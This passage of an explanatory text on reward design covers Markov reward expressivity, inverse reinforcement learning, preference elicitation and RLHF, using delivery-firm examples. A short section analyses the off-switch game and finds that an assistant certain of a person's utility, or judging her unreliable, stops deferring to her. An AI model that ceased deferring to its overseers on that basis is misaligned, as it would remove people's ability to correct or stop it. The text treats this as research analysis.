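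Each side also claims that its method is more general. Silver and colleagues say that a solution for scalar rewards will cover the special cases, while Vamplew and colleagues say that a scalar is just a reward vector (a list of rewards) with one entry. These claims do little to settle the disagreement, because the agent that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley propose still combines its vector into one number, though the agent does this instead of the designer.

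### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, gave the reward hypothesis a form that they could test mathematically. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and tries to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing his rewards. Alice can specify a task in three ways:

1. A set of acceptable policies, which must all tie for the highest expected total reward while every other policy earns less.
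2. A partial ordering of policies, which says for some pairs which policy is better or that they tie, and leaves other pairs open.
3. A partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

For each kind, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express. The delivery van can illustrate their main counterexample, which has two states and two actions. Suppose the van alternates forever between town and country legs, starting in town. A deterministic policy chooses either fast or careful driving for each place, so there are four policies. The firm accepts the two that drive fast in one place and carefully in the other, and rejects the two that drive the same way in both.

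Let town(fast) be the reward for a fast town leg, and so on. The town legs come first, third, fifth and so on, so their discounts are 1, γ², γ⁴ and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ²). The country legs come one step later, so their discounts add up to γ/(1 − γ²). The policy that drives fast in town and carefully in the country therefore has the value

V(fast, careful) = [town(fast) + γ × country(careful)] ÷ (1 − γ²).

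The other three values have the same form, and it follows that

V(fast, careful) + V(careful, fast) = V(fast, fast) + V(careful, careful),

because each side contains the same four rewards. If both acceptable policies were better than both rejected ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the task. Abel and colleagues show that choosing a different discount doesn't help, and neither does changing where the actions lead.

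A task may still have a reward if the acceptable policies don't have to tie. Suppose the firm rejects only the policy that always drives fast. No Markov reward can give the other three policies the same value and the rejected policy a lower one, because the equation would then give all four the same value. But a reward of 1 for each careful leg ranks all three acceptable policies above the rejected one, with the policy that always drives carefully at the top.

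#### An algorithm that finds a reward or shows that none exists

A policy's value is the sum of each reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to earn it. Alice knows these discounted counts if she knows the environment, so only the rewards are unknown. Each requirement that one policy have a higher value than another is then a linear inequality in the rewards.

Abel and colleagues' algorithm requires better policies to win by at least a margin ε and uses linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards; otherwise no suitable reward exists. For the van, it would require

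V(fast, careful) = V(careful, fast),

V(fast, careful) ≥ V(fast, fast) + ε,

V(fast, careful) ≥ V(careful, careful) + ε.

Adding the two inequalities shows that twice the value of an acceptable policy is at least V(fast, fast) + V(careful, careful) + 2ε. But twice that value equals V(fast, fast) + V(careful, careful) by the earlier equation, so ε cannot be positive.

For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to check rejected policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any worse policy can be turned into the best one through a series of single-state improvements, and the series must pass through one of these rejected policies before reaching the acceptable set.

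The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but the problem can take a long time to write down. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, too many for anyone to rank. Alice must also know which environment Bob will work in, because Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

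They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks at random, though, so these results don't show how often real tasks have no Markov reward.

### A fifth condition, about time

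Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. If the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, each history has a utility, and we can turn utilities into rewards by paying the agent for each change:

reward for a step = u(history including that step) − u(history before it).

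If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it need not be Markov.

Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. It says that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and that this factor depends only on the step. For a step t and any histories A and B,

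u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

For example, suppose a van has an even chance of a good day or a bad one, and must wait an hour before one of them. If the factor for waiting is 1, the firm doesn't care which day the wait comes before. If the factor is less than 1, the firm would rather the wait came before the bad day.

Rearranging the equation shows that u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same for every A. It therefore depends only on t, and we can call it r(t):

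u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

The same formula applies to each step of A in turn, so the utility of a history is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have such rewards and discounts if and only if they meet all five conditions.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier used a simpler condition, that putting the same step before two histories never changes which one the agent prefers. Together with the four conditions, this gives the same formula, except that γ(t) may be greater than 1. The formula follows because u(t, then A) and u(A) represent the same preferences over continuations, so u(t, then A) must equal a multiple of u(A) plus a constant. The multiple is the discount for the step, and the constant is its reward.

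The discount can vary from step to step. A final delivery can have a discount of 0, so nothing after it counts, while an ordinary step has a discount of 1. Most learning algorithms use a constant discount. Pitis argued in 2019 that a constant discount cannot represent every rational preference.

The firm that wants one fast leg and one careful leg breaks the fifth condition. After a fast town leg it prefers a careful country leg, so the condition implies that it prefers the careful country leg even with no town leg before it. But after a careful town leg it prefers a fast country leg, so the condition also implies that it prefers the fast country leg with no town leg before it. The firm still meets the other four conditions, because it ranks trips by their average value.

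#### Goals that break one of the first four conditions

Now suppose the firm wants the highest average speed, provided that average care is at least 5. It can drive flat out (10 for speed, 0 for care), crawl (0 and 10) or drive steadily (7 and 6). It prefers driving steadily to driving flat out, because driving flat out fails the care requirement. But if it mixes each option half and half with crawling, the flat-out mixture averages 5 for speed and 5 for care, while the steady mixture averages 3.5 and 8. Both mixtures meet the requirement, so the firm now prefers the flat-out mixture, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that requirements on averages can also violate continuity.

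Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective tasks, risk-averse tasks, and modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise lists the reward hypothesis among the assumptions that researchers should relax. Skalse and Abate's result is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists. Whether the hypothesis is false depends on whether "goals" include preferences that break the five conditions. Some ordinary goals do include such preferences, such as that of a firm with a legal limit on its average breakage rate.

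### Adding memory to the state

If preferences meet the first four conditions but not the fifth, the designer can add memory to the state. During the country leg, the van's state could include how it drove in town. The designer can then give a reward of 16 for a country leg driven differently from the town leg and 0 for everything else. This reward is Markov in the larger state, and its total is the value of the trip.

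The same method works for counting. Suppose a day is worth 1 if the van visits the depot exactly once and 0 otherwise. Without memory, a visit must earn a positive reward if one visit is to be better than none. A second visit would then earn the same reward, perhaps discounted, so it could never make the day worse. The designer can solve this by adding a counter to the state:

| Visits so far | What the van does | New count | Reward |
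|---|---|---|---|
| None | Visits the depot | One | +1 |
| One | Visits the depot | More than one | −1 |
| More than one | Visits the depot | More than one | 0 |
| Any | Goes elsewhere | Same as before | 0 |

With no discounting during the day, the rewards add up to 1 after exactly one visit and to 0 otherwise. Each reward is the change in the day's utility, as in Bowling and colleagues' formula, but computed from the counter instead of the full history. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form of this device, called a reward machine. It has a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them and a reward function for each move.

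Adding memory multiplies the number of states. If the van can be in 50 places, the counter raises the number of states from 50 to 150. With ten depots that each need exactly one visit, ten separate counters would have 59,049 combinations, which makes almost 3 million states. A second visit to any depot ruins the day, so the designer can treat all failed days as one memory state. That leaves 1,025 memory states and 51,250 states in total. Remembering the whole route would be impractical, since 20 moves among 50 places can produce about 10³⁴ sequences. Abel and colleagues also doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning.

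For a utility such as speed multiplied by care, the state can include the running totals of both. If a trip has ten legs and each leg scores from 0 to 10 on both dimensions, there are up to 10,201 pairs of totals. The designer can then reward the agent after each leg with the change in the product of the totals. If the totals go from 10 and 8 to 15 and 14, the product rises from 80 to 210 and the reward is 130. This answers Vamplew and colleagues' objection that with non-linear functions the agent receives no reward until the end of the task, which slows learning. They also ask why an agent that needs the separate totals should learn only from a combined reward, and that objection still holds.

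Giving an agent memory does not fix a failure of independence. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. They treat this as a failure of the fifth condition. If the agent remembers the first reward, a Markov reward can make this policy optimal. But even then, no Markov reward can reproduce the agent's whole ranking of lotteries, because subtracting a penalty for variance from the expected total violates independence.

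Finding a small memory that still contains everything relevant is itself a research problem. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which an agent can calculate its utility over full histories recursively, with separate rules for combining values over time and under risk. It then uses this result to shrink the state.

### Reward vectors and other ways of stating a goal

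The designer can also keep the state unchanged and use several rewards, with a minimum for each total. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that this works for the two-state counterexample. Suppose the discount is 0.9, each fast leg earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and each careful leg earns 0 on both. A policy is acceptable if its discounted total is at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second.

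| Town | Country | First total | Second total | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 | 0 | No |
| Careful | Fast | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Fast | Careful | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Fast | Fast | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proves that reward vectors with minimums can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy take the same actions equally often in every state. The vector may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, so a task with one acceptable policy can need up to 80 rewards, although one is sometimes enough. The minimums don't rank the acceptable policies. A designer who wants strict priorities among the rewards can use the lexicographic framework in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025).

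Randomised policies are harder to exclude. If the van tosses a coin before every leg, its expected totals are 5 and −5, which meet both minimums, even though it drives both legs the same way on half its trips. No other Markov rewards and minimums would exclude this policy while allowing the two acceptable ones, because on average it takes each action as often as an even mixture of those two and so meets any minimums that they both meet. A reward that also depends on how the van drove the town leg does exclude the coin-tossing policy, which then earns only half as much as either acceptable policy.

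Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating goals, including Markov rewards, reward machines and reward vectors. They count one way as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The table lists five of the 17, each with a goal it cannot express.

| Way of stating a goal | What a policy's score measures | A goal it cannot express |
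|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum | Drive fast on exactly one of two legs |
| Reward machine | The same, with finite memory | Reach the depot eventually, however late |
| Linear temporal logic (formulas about what happens over time) | Probability that the formula is true | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies when nothing is left to chance |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Do well in the first hour, whatever happens later |
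| Any function of whole histories | Average value of a history | Reach the depot with a probability of at least half, with no benefit from a higher probability |

Reward machines can't express the second goal because a tiny change to a policy changes its discounted reward only slightly. A van with a one-in-a-million chance of going to the depot each day will almost certainly get there eventually, while a van with no chance never will. To express the goal, the two vans' rewards would have to differ by a large amount, however small the daily chance.

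Subramani and colleagues found no method that was both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise. For instance, a function of several expected total rewards can represent any scoring of policies that depends only on how often they make each move, where a move is a combination of place, action and next place. But with 50 places and 4 actions, it could need 10,000 separate rewards, one for each move. The comparison assumes a constant discount and policies that ignore the past, and some of the results change if policies can use memory.

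Subramani and colleagues also warn that many methods for learning rewards from people assume that a Markov reward can express the task. Suppose such a method fits a separate reward to each kind of leg, using the firm's values of 16, 16, 0 and 0 for the four possible trips. If the data contain all four trips equally often and the method minimises squared error, it will predict 8 for every trip. More data of the same kind would not improve the predictions.

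## Inferring one person's utility function from choices

A designer must know a utility function before turning it into rewards. Suppose one manager's preferences determine the delivery firm's goals. If each delivery had 30 yes-or-no features instead of the earlier 20, she would have to value 2³⁰ outcomes, or about 1.07 billion. At one a minute without stopping, this would take her about 2,040 years.

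An additive function would cut this to 30 weights, which would take half an hour. A function that also has a coefficient for every pair of features needs 30 + 435 = 465 numbers, which would take just under eight hours. Including a coefficient for every group of three would add 4,060 more.

The designer saves this time by assuming that the other interactions are zero, which may be false. For example, if the designer fits an additive function to the vase firm's utilities by least squares, an intact vase gets 9 if it is on time and 7 if it is late, and a smashed one gets 1 or −1. The right values are 10, 6, 0 and 0. The system would then spend money on rushing smashed vases, and it would value speed for intact ones at half the right amount. More answers from the firm would not change these numbers. The question about matched and crossed lotteries can show that an additive function is wrong,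 but only if someone asks it about the right features.

### What each kind of data can determine

A function can be small enough to learn and still not be identifiable. A function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, up to changes that make no difference.

| Data | What unlimited data can determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Choices among sure outcomes | The order of the outcomes | The spacing |
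| Choices among lotteries, if the four conditions hold | The order and the spacing | The zero point and unit |
| Behaviour over many steps, if the person plans in a known way | How much better one policy is than another, relative to the noise in the choices | How the value is divided among the steps |
| Behaviour over many steps, if the way the person plans is unknown | What the person does | What the person wants |

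Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the first row with a simulation. They drew a hidden utility curve, generated 30 comparisons from it and fitted a new curve to those comparisons. The fitted curve gave the same preferences as the hidden one but had different heights.

Asking about lotteries quickly narrows down the spacing between utilities. Suppose a late parcel's utility could be anywhere between 0 (damaged) and 1 (on time). The designer offers the manager a choice between a certain late parcel and an even chance of an on-time or a damaged one. Her answer rules out half the range. If each later gamble sets the chance of an on-time parcel at the midpoint of the remaining range, ten answers leave a range about 0.001 wide, provided she makes no mistakes.

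### Learning a reward from behaviour

People answer few questions about gambles, but they leave long records of their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is a way to find a reward that would explain that behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had already been working on almost the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". The largest application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on the model improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

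These methods commonly assume that people plan well but choose with some randomness. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. The probability of the action is then

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) ÷ [sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all available actions b].

Many rewards produce exactly the same probabilities. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and let

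new reward = old reward + γ × expected h(next state) − h(state).

If a trip passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + [γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁)] + [γ³h(s₃) − γ²h(s₂)] + …

If h is bounded and γ is below 1, everything cancels except −h(s₀), so the change lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. It also lowers Q(s, a) by h(s) for every action available in s. This shift multiplies the numerator and denominator of the probability formula by the same factor, so the person's behaviour stays the same.

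Kang (2026) proves this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the converse: for a fixed environment and discount, two rewards lead to the same behaviour only if they differ in this way.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that one reward in such a family is the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action. It gives a driver the highest reward for doing whatever that driver usually does. It is still enough to compare two policies in the same environment, because switching to another reward in the family changes both policies' values by the same amount.

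The comparison has no natural unit, though. A driver who takes the better of two roads 73% of the time might value it 1 point more and choose with a little noise, or value it 10 points more and choose with ten times as much noise.

#### When the environment changes

Suppose a van goes from the depot to either a junction, by the motorway, or a village, by the back road, and then makes its delivery. Here are two rewards that explain why the driver prefers the back road:

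| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the motorway | 0 | 5 |
| Take the back road | 0 | 6 |
| Deliver from the junction | 5 | 0 |
| Deliver from the village | 6 | 0 |

Both give the motorway a total of 5 and the back road a total of 6. Reward B comes from reward A if h is 5 at the junction, 6 at the village and 0 elsewhere. (The trip is short, so the discount can be 1.)

Now the council changes the road layout, so that the motorway leads to the village and the back road leads to the junction. Under reward A the motorway is worth 6 and the back road 5, so the van should switch to the motorway, but under reward B it should stay on the back road. If the driver cares about deliveries, a system that learned reward B will take the wrong road every time, even though it predicted the driver perfectly before the change.

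The h terms stop cancelling when an action leads somewhere new, because reward B contains the value of the place where the action used to lead. Closing a road would not have caused this problem, as long as the remaining roads still led where they did before.

The designer could watch what the driver does after the change. In principle, observing a perfect planner in sufficiently varied environments removes the ambiguity. The ambiguity also disappears if the designer knows the reward of one action in every state. In John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company should replace its engines, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. If two rewards explain the same behaviour and give the known action the same value, the addition for that action must be zero, so h(state) = γ × expected h(next state). The largest absolute value of h is then no more than γ times itself.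 Since γ is less than 1, h must be zero everywhere.

Kang calls this a normalisation, because some reward will fit the behaviour whatever value the designer states. However, a value chosen for convenience is enough only if the environment stays the same. If the designer sets the known action's reward to zero and its true reward is different, the fitted reward can still fail on the new road layout.

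Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method from 2017, is designed to learn h and the reward separately. According to Kang, it succeeds only if the reward depends on the state alone, an action taken in a given state always has the same result, the environment's states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum.

### Separating goals from mistakes

So far the driver has planned well apart from a little randomness. Suppose instead that a dispatcher always uses the motorway, where half the parcels break. He may value a late parcel at 4 on the scale from 0 to 10, which makes the motorway's average of 5 better. Or he may value it at 6, as the firm does, and wrongly believe that 70% of parcels survive the motorway. A system that copied the first goal would keep breaking half its parcels, while one that copied the second and knew the true survival rate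 would use the back road.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem extends. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who already knows the complete policy still has to work out which reward and which planner produced it. Any reward is possible, since there is always a planner that would turn it into that policy. For example, the observer could conclude any of the following:

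- The dispatcher wants nothing, and his planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he does it perfectly.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does, and he always picks the worst action.

The three explanations above are almost equally simple, so the usual scientific practice of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data does little to decide among them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Given the simplest pair of reward and planner that fits the dispatcher's choices, a short program can apply the planner to the reward to get his policy, and a few more lines can turn that policy into any of the three explanations. Each is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. Every pair also has an opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and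 plans in reverse, that fits just as well and is about as simple.

These results depend on the programming language, but they hold for any language in which such steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the correct explanation is considerably more complex than the three absurd ones. A correct account of the planner would have to state how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but their case against simplicity hardly depends on it, because an assistant can't use simplicity to choose between the dispatcher's goal and its exact opposite if the two are equally simple.

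Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that facts about what is cannot alone establish what ought to be. Their remedy is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Some methods assume that people make a particular kind of error. For example, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with biases such as putting too much weight on the near future. Others begin with a planner that makes only random errors and adjust it to fit the person's behaviour. A wrong assumption about errors can lead a system to assign high probability to the wrong goal.

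The designer can also look for evidence beyond ordinary behaviour. If someone tells the dispatcher that only half the parcels survive and he switches to the back road, he probably had the firm's goal and a false belief. If he stays on the motorway, he probably doesn't mind the breakages so much. Strictly, the theorem still applies, because his response is also behaviour and an observer could invent a planner to explain it. The designer has to assume that the news corrected his belief without changing his goal. Similarly, if the dispatcher says "I took the wrong road", that is useful evidence of a mistake only if people usually mean it. But these assumptions are much weaker than assuming that he never errs, and most firms would readily make them.

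### Attention, habit and noise

Asking someone to compare two options avoids the problem of long-term planning, but not every comparison gets the same attention. In Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the logarithm of the odds that a person picks x over y is

default + attention × [reward of x − reward of y].

The default covers habits such as picking the first option or the more familiar format. Attention is low when the difference between the options is hard to see. Both the default and attention can vary from one pair of options to another.

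If the manager picks x 60% of the time, the left-hand side is about 0.4. She may value x 0.4 points more and give the choice her full attention, or value it 4 points more and give the choice a tenth of her attention. Or she may value the two equally and favor x out of habit, with a default of 0.4. Xing proves that any rewards can fit a given set of comparison probabilities if the defaults are free to vary. If every default is zero, any rewards that rank the more frequently chosen option higher in each pair will fit, because attention can vary between pairs to match the probabilities. Neither a larger reward model nor more answers of the same kind can resolve this ambiguity.

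The usual way to fit a reward to comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's and sets the default to 0 and attention to 1. It can rank two plans in the wrong order even if, for every pair, the manager usually picks the one she would prefer on reflection. Suppose that, on reflection, she would rank plan A above B and B above C. She compares each pair equally often, and picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Plan C's flaw is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. The fitted model ranks B first because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

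Low attention also makes each answer less informative. Suppose the designer knows that one plan is better by 1 point and wants to find out which, with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's formula gives a minimum of 4 answers with full attention and 325 with a tenth of that attention. The designer would do better to make the difference easier to see, for instance by putting the two plans' breakage rates side by side.

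Response times can help distinguish a close decision from an easy one. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, which is very little but far more than the choice itself carried (0.0001 bits). However, judging angles differs from judging what one wants, and a slow answer could also mean the person was checking something hard to see.

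#### Two anchor questions

Even if a designer can rule out habits and changing attention, a person's answers may be noisier for some outcomes than for others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each output an average reward r and a spread s, as in Thurstone's model. Comparisons can't determine these numbers uniquely, because the choice probabilities stay the same if you add a constant to every average or multiply every average and spread by the same positive number.

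An expected-utility function can have any zero point and unit, so leaving them undetermined would be harmless. But people who train language models usually compare answers to the same prompt. Without comparisons across prompts, each prompt can have its own zero point and unit, so a reward of 3 on one prompt may not mean the same as a reward of 3 on another.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding two yes-or-no questions about each output, such as "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it good?" Let the thresholds for a yes be τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₂ higher, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that have the observed shares of yes answers to their left. Then

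s = (τ₂ − τ₁) ÷ (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a delivery is rated acceptable in 84% of answers and good in 50%, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the delivery's average and spread are both 1. If another delivery is rated acceptable in 98% of answers and good in 50%, z₁ is about 2, so the average is still 1 but the spread is 0.5.

This is consistent with Xing's result, because Fang and colleagues assume that each output has its own bell-shaped noise and that thresholds stay fixed. These assumptions exclude habits and attention that depends on the pair. So far they have tested the method with anchor labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Whether a person's idea of "good" is steady enough for the method remains to be tested.

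### Asking for the numbers directly

Instead of inferring the manager's utilities from her choices, a designer could ask her about them in one of two standard ways. The designer can describe a gamble and ask what certain sum would be just as good. Or the designer can name a certain sum and ask what chance of winning would make a gamble just as good, a method called the standard gamble.

Someone with a single expected-utility function must give consistent answers when an interviewer measures it by two different methods. Suppose the manager says that an even chance of £200 or nothing is as good as £80 for certain. If nothing has utility 0 and £200 has utility 1, £80 has utility 0.5. The interviewer then asks what chance of £200, and otherwise nothing, would be as good as a certain £80. She should say 50%. If she says 60%, the second method gives £80 a utility of 0.6, and no single utility function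 fits both answers.

John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker ran this kind of check in 1985, feeding people's answers from one procedure into the other. The two procedures gave systematically different functions for the same people. For gains, people seemed more cautious when stating a chance than when stating a sum. Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that someone who has to state a chance treats the certain £80 as already theirs. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain £120 or lose £80, and the person demands better odds because losses weigh more heavily than gains.

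A third procedure, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed in 1996, avoids errors caused by the way the manager weighs probabilities. The interviewer asks for the sum x that makes an even chance of x or £10 as good as an even chance of £100 or £50. The interviewer then asks for the sum y that makes an even chance of y or £10 as good as an even chance of x or £50. Each increase, from £100 to x and from x to y, makes up for the same drop from £50 to £10. The two increases are therefore equal in utility, even if the manager treats an even chance as if it were 40%. However, a mistake about x carries over to y.

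No procedure can decide which answer the manager should stand by. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments about the Allais choices, after which some changed their minds about which choice was rational. If the manager's answers imply a utility of 0.6 for a late parcel under one procedure and 0.8 under another, the designer can show her both numbers and ask her to reconsider. If she still can't settle on a number, the system should record a range.

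### Forced answers and the value of asking again

Most comparison data cannot record a range of values, because the person has to pick one option. If the manager's value for a late parcel is unsettled between 0.6 and 0.8, she has no preference between the tunnel and either version of the coast road, so she may pick the tunnel one day and a coast road the next. But she always prefers the repaired coast road to the old one.

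A model with a single utility function and random noise can't fit both patterns, so it has to treat some of her answers as errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will appear to make mistakes.

They suggest letting people select both options and fitting several utility functions to the answers. In one simulation, they generated 100 choices from two hidden functions, and the learner recovered both, up to order-preserving changes. They distinguish this case from one where a person has a single utility function but can't tell two close options apart. That person also needs an answer other than "A" or "B", but doesn't need a second function.

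How often the manager seems to make mistakes also affects whether an assistant should consult her. Suppose she does have a definite value for a late parcel, but the assistant knows only that this value is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. The assistant can take the tunnel, take the coast road or let her choose.

| Value of a late parcel | Tunnel | Coast road | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
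| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Letting her choose is best, because she will take the tunnel in the first case and the coast road in the second, and the assistant can't tell which case applies. It should ask her as long as asking lowers her utility by less than 0.01. An assistant that replaced its uncertainty with a single estimate of 0.7 would calculate the same averages for the two roads, but it would expect her to choose the coast road and so would find no benefit in asking.

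Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first analysed this situation as the "off-switch game", in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. Benavoli and colleagues extend the analysis to an assistant that learns from comparisons. An uncertain assistant always does at least as well by deferring to the person if she never makes mistakes. If she makes mistakes, an assistant that is certain of her utility function never has a reason to defer. In 1,000 simulated cases with 30 noisy comparisons each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while assistants that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

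In the example, a wrong choice by the manager loses 0.02 in one case and 0.04 in the other. If she errs equally often in both, asking her is worthwhile only if she errs less than a third of the time. Forcing her to answer when she has no preference can hide that fact and also make her look unreliable, which gives the assistant a reason to stop asking her about those choices.

Uncertainty protects the manager only if the assistant's list of possible utility functions includes hers or one close to it. An assistant that considers only the values 0.6 and 0.65 for a late parcel will take the tunnel without asking, which is the wrong choice if the right value is 0.8. The assistant also has less reason to defer as it becomes surer of her preferences, whether or not it has learned them correctly.

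### Averaging the candidates

When nobody is available to ask, the assistant has to choose a road itself. It can multiply each candidate function by its probability and add the results, which again gives a single utility function. If a late parcel's utility is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, the combined function gives it 0.7, and the coast road has a slightly higher expected utility.

The result depends on how the candidates are scaled. Each candidate's unit is arbitrary, so the first could just as well give damaged, late and on-time parcels 0, 6 and 10, while the second gives them 0, 0.8 and 1. The averages are then 0, 3.4 and 5.5, which puts a late parcel only 62% of the way from damaged to on time, and the tunnel now ranks higher.

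Giving every candidate the same values for two outcomes prevents such accidents, but the designer must still choose which two. If both candidates share the same values for damaged and on-time parcels, the value of a late parcel is 70% of the way from damaged to on-time. Matching the values for damaged and late parcels instead puts it at 69%, and matching those for late and on-time parcels puts it at 73%. An assistant offered a gamble with a 71% chance of an on-time parcel and a 29% chance of a damaged one would prefer it to a certain late parcel on the first two scales and refuse it on the third.

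The manager's choices can't show which scale is right, because changing a candidate's unit doesn't change the preferences it describes. The designer has to assume, for example, that the difference between a damaged parcel and an on-time one matters equally whichever candidate is correct. The assistant doesn't need that assumption when every candidate favours the same road.

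## Fitting one reward model to many people and optimising it

An assistant needs a common scale to average several guesses about one manager's utility function. A developer that serves thousands of customers needs one to combine their utilities, but the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't require the developer to choose a scale. The developer pools everyone's comparisons, fits one reward model as if a single person had made them all, and trains a language model to score highly on it.

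### The usual procedure

Suppose the delivery firm wants a language model to answer customers' messages. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the standard steps. The developer trains the model to imitate good replies, then shows people pairs of replies to the same message and asks which they prefer. A reward model gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into predicted choices:

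P(x chosen over y) = exp(r(x)) ÷ [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))].

The developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 75 of 100 people choose x over y, the best prediction is 75%, so exp(r(x) − r(y)) must equal 3 and x must score about 1.10 more than y.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to maximise

average score − λ × (distance from the starting policy).

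The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the replies have moved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/λ) ÷ [sum of the same product over all replies].

If the model starts out equally likely to produce x or y and λ is 1, it ends up producing x 75% of the time, as often as people chose it. Halving λ squares the odds, from 3:1 to 9:1, so the model produces x 90% of the time.

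### What pooling loses

Reply X is short, while reply Y is longer because it also explains how to claim for a damaged parcel. Suppose 60% of customers have intact parcels and prefer X by 1 unit of utility, because it saves them some reading. The other 40% have damaged parcels and prefer Y by 10 units. If we accept these units as comparable between customers, Y is better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. But if every customer picks the reply they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons and gets a score about 0.41 higher. With λ at 0.1, a system that was equally likely to send either reply before optimisation would send X 98% of the time afterwards.

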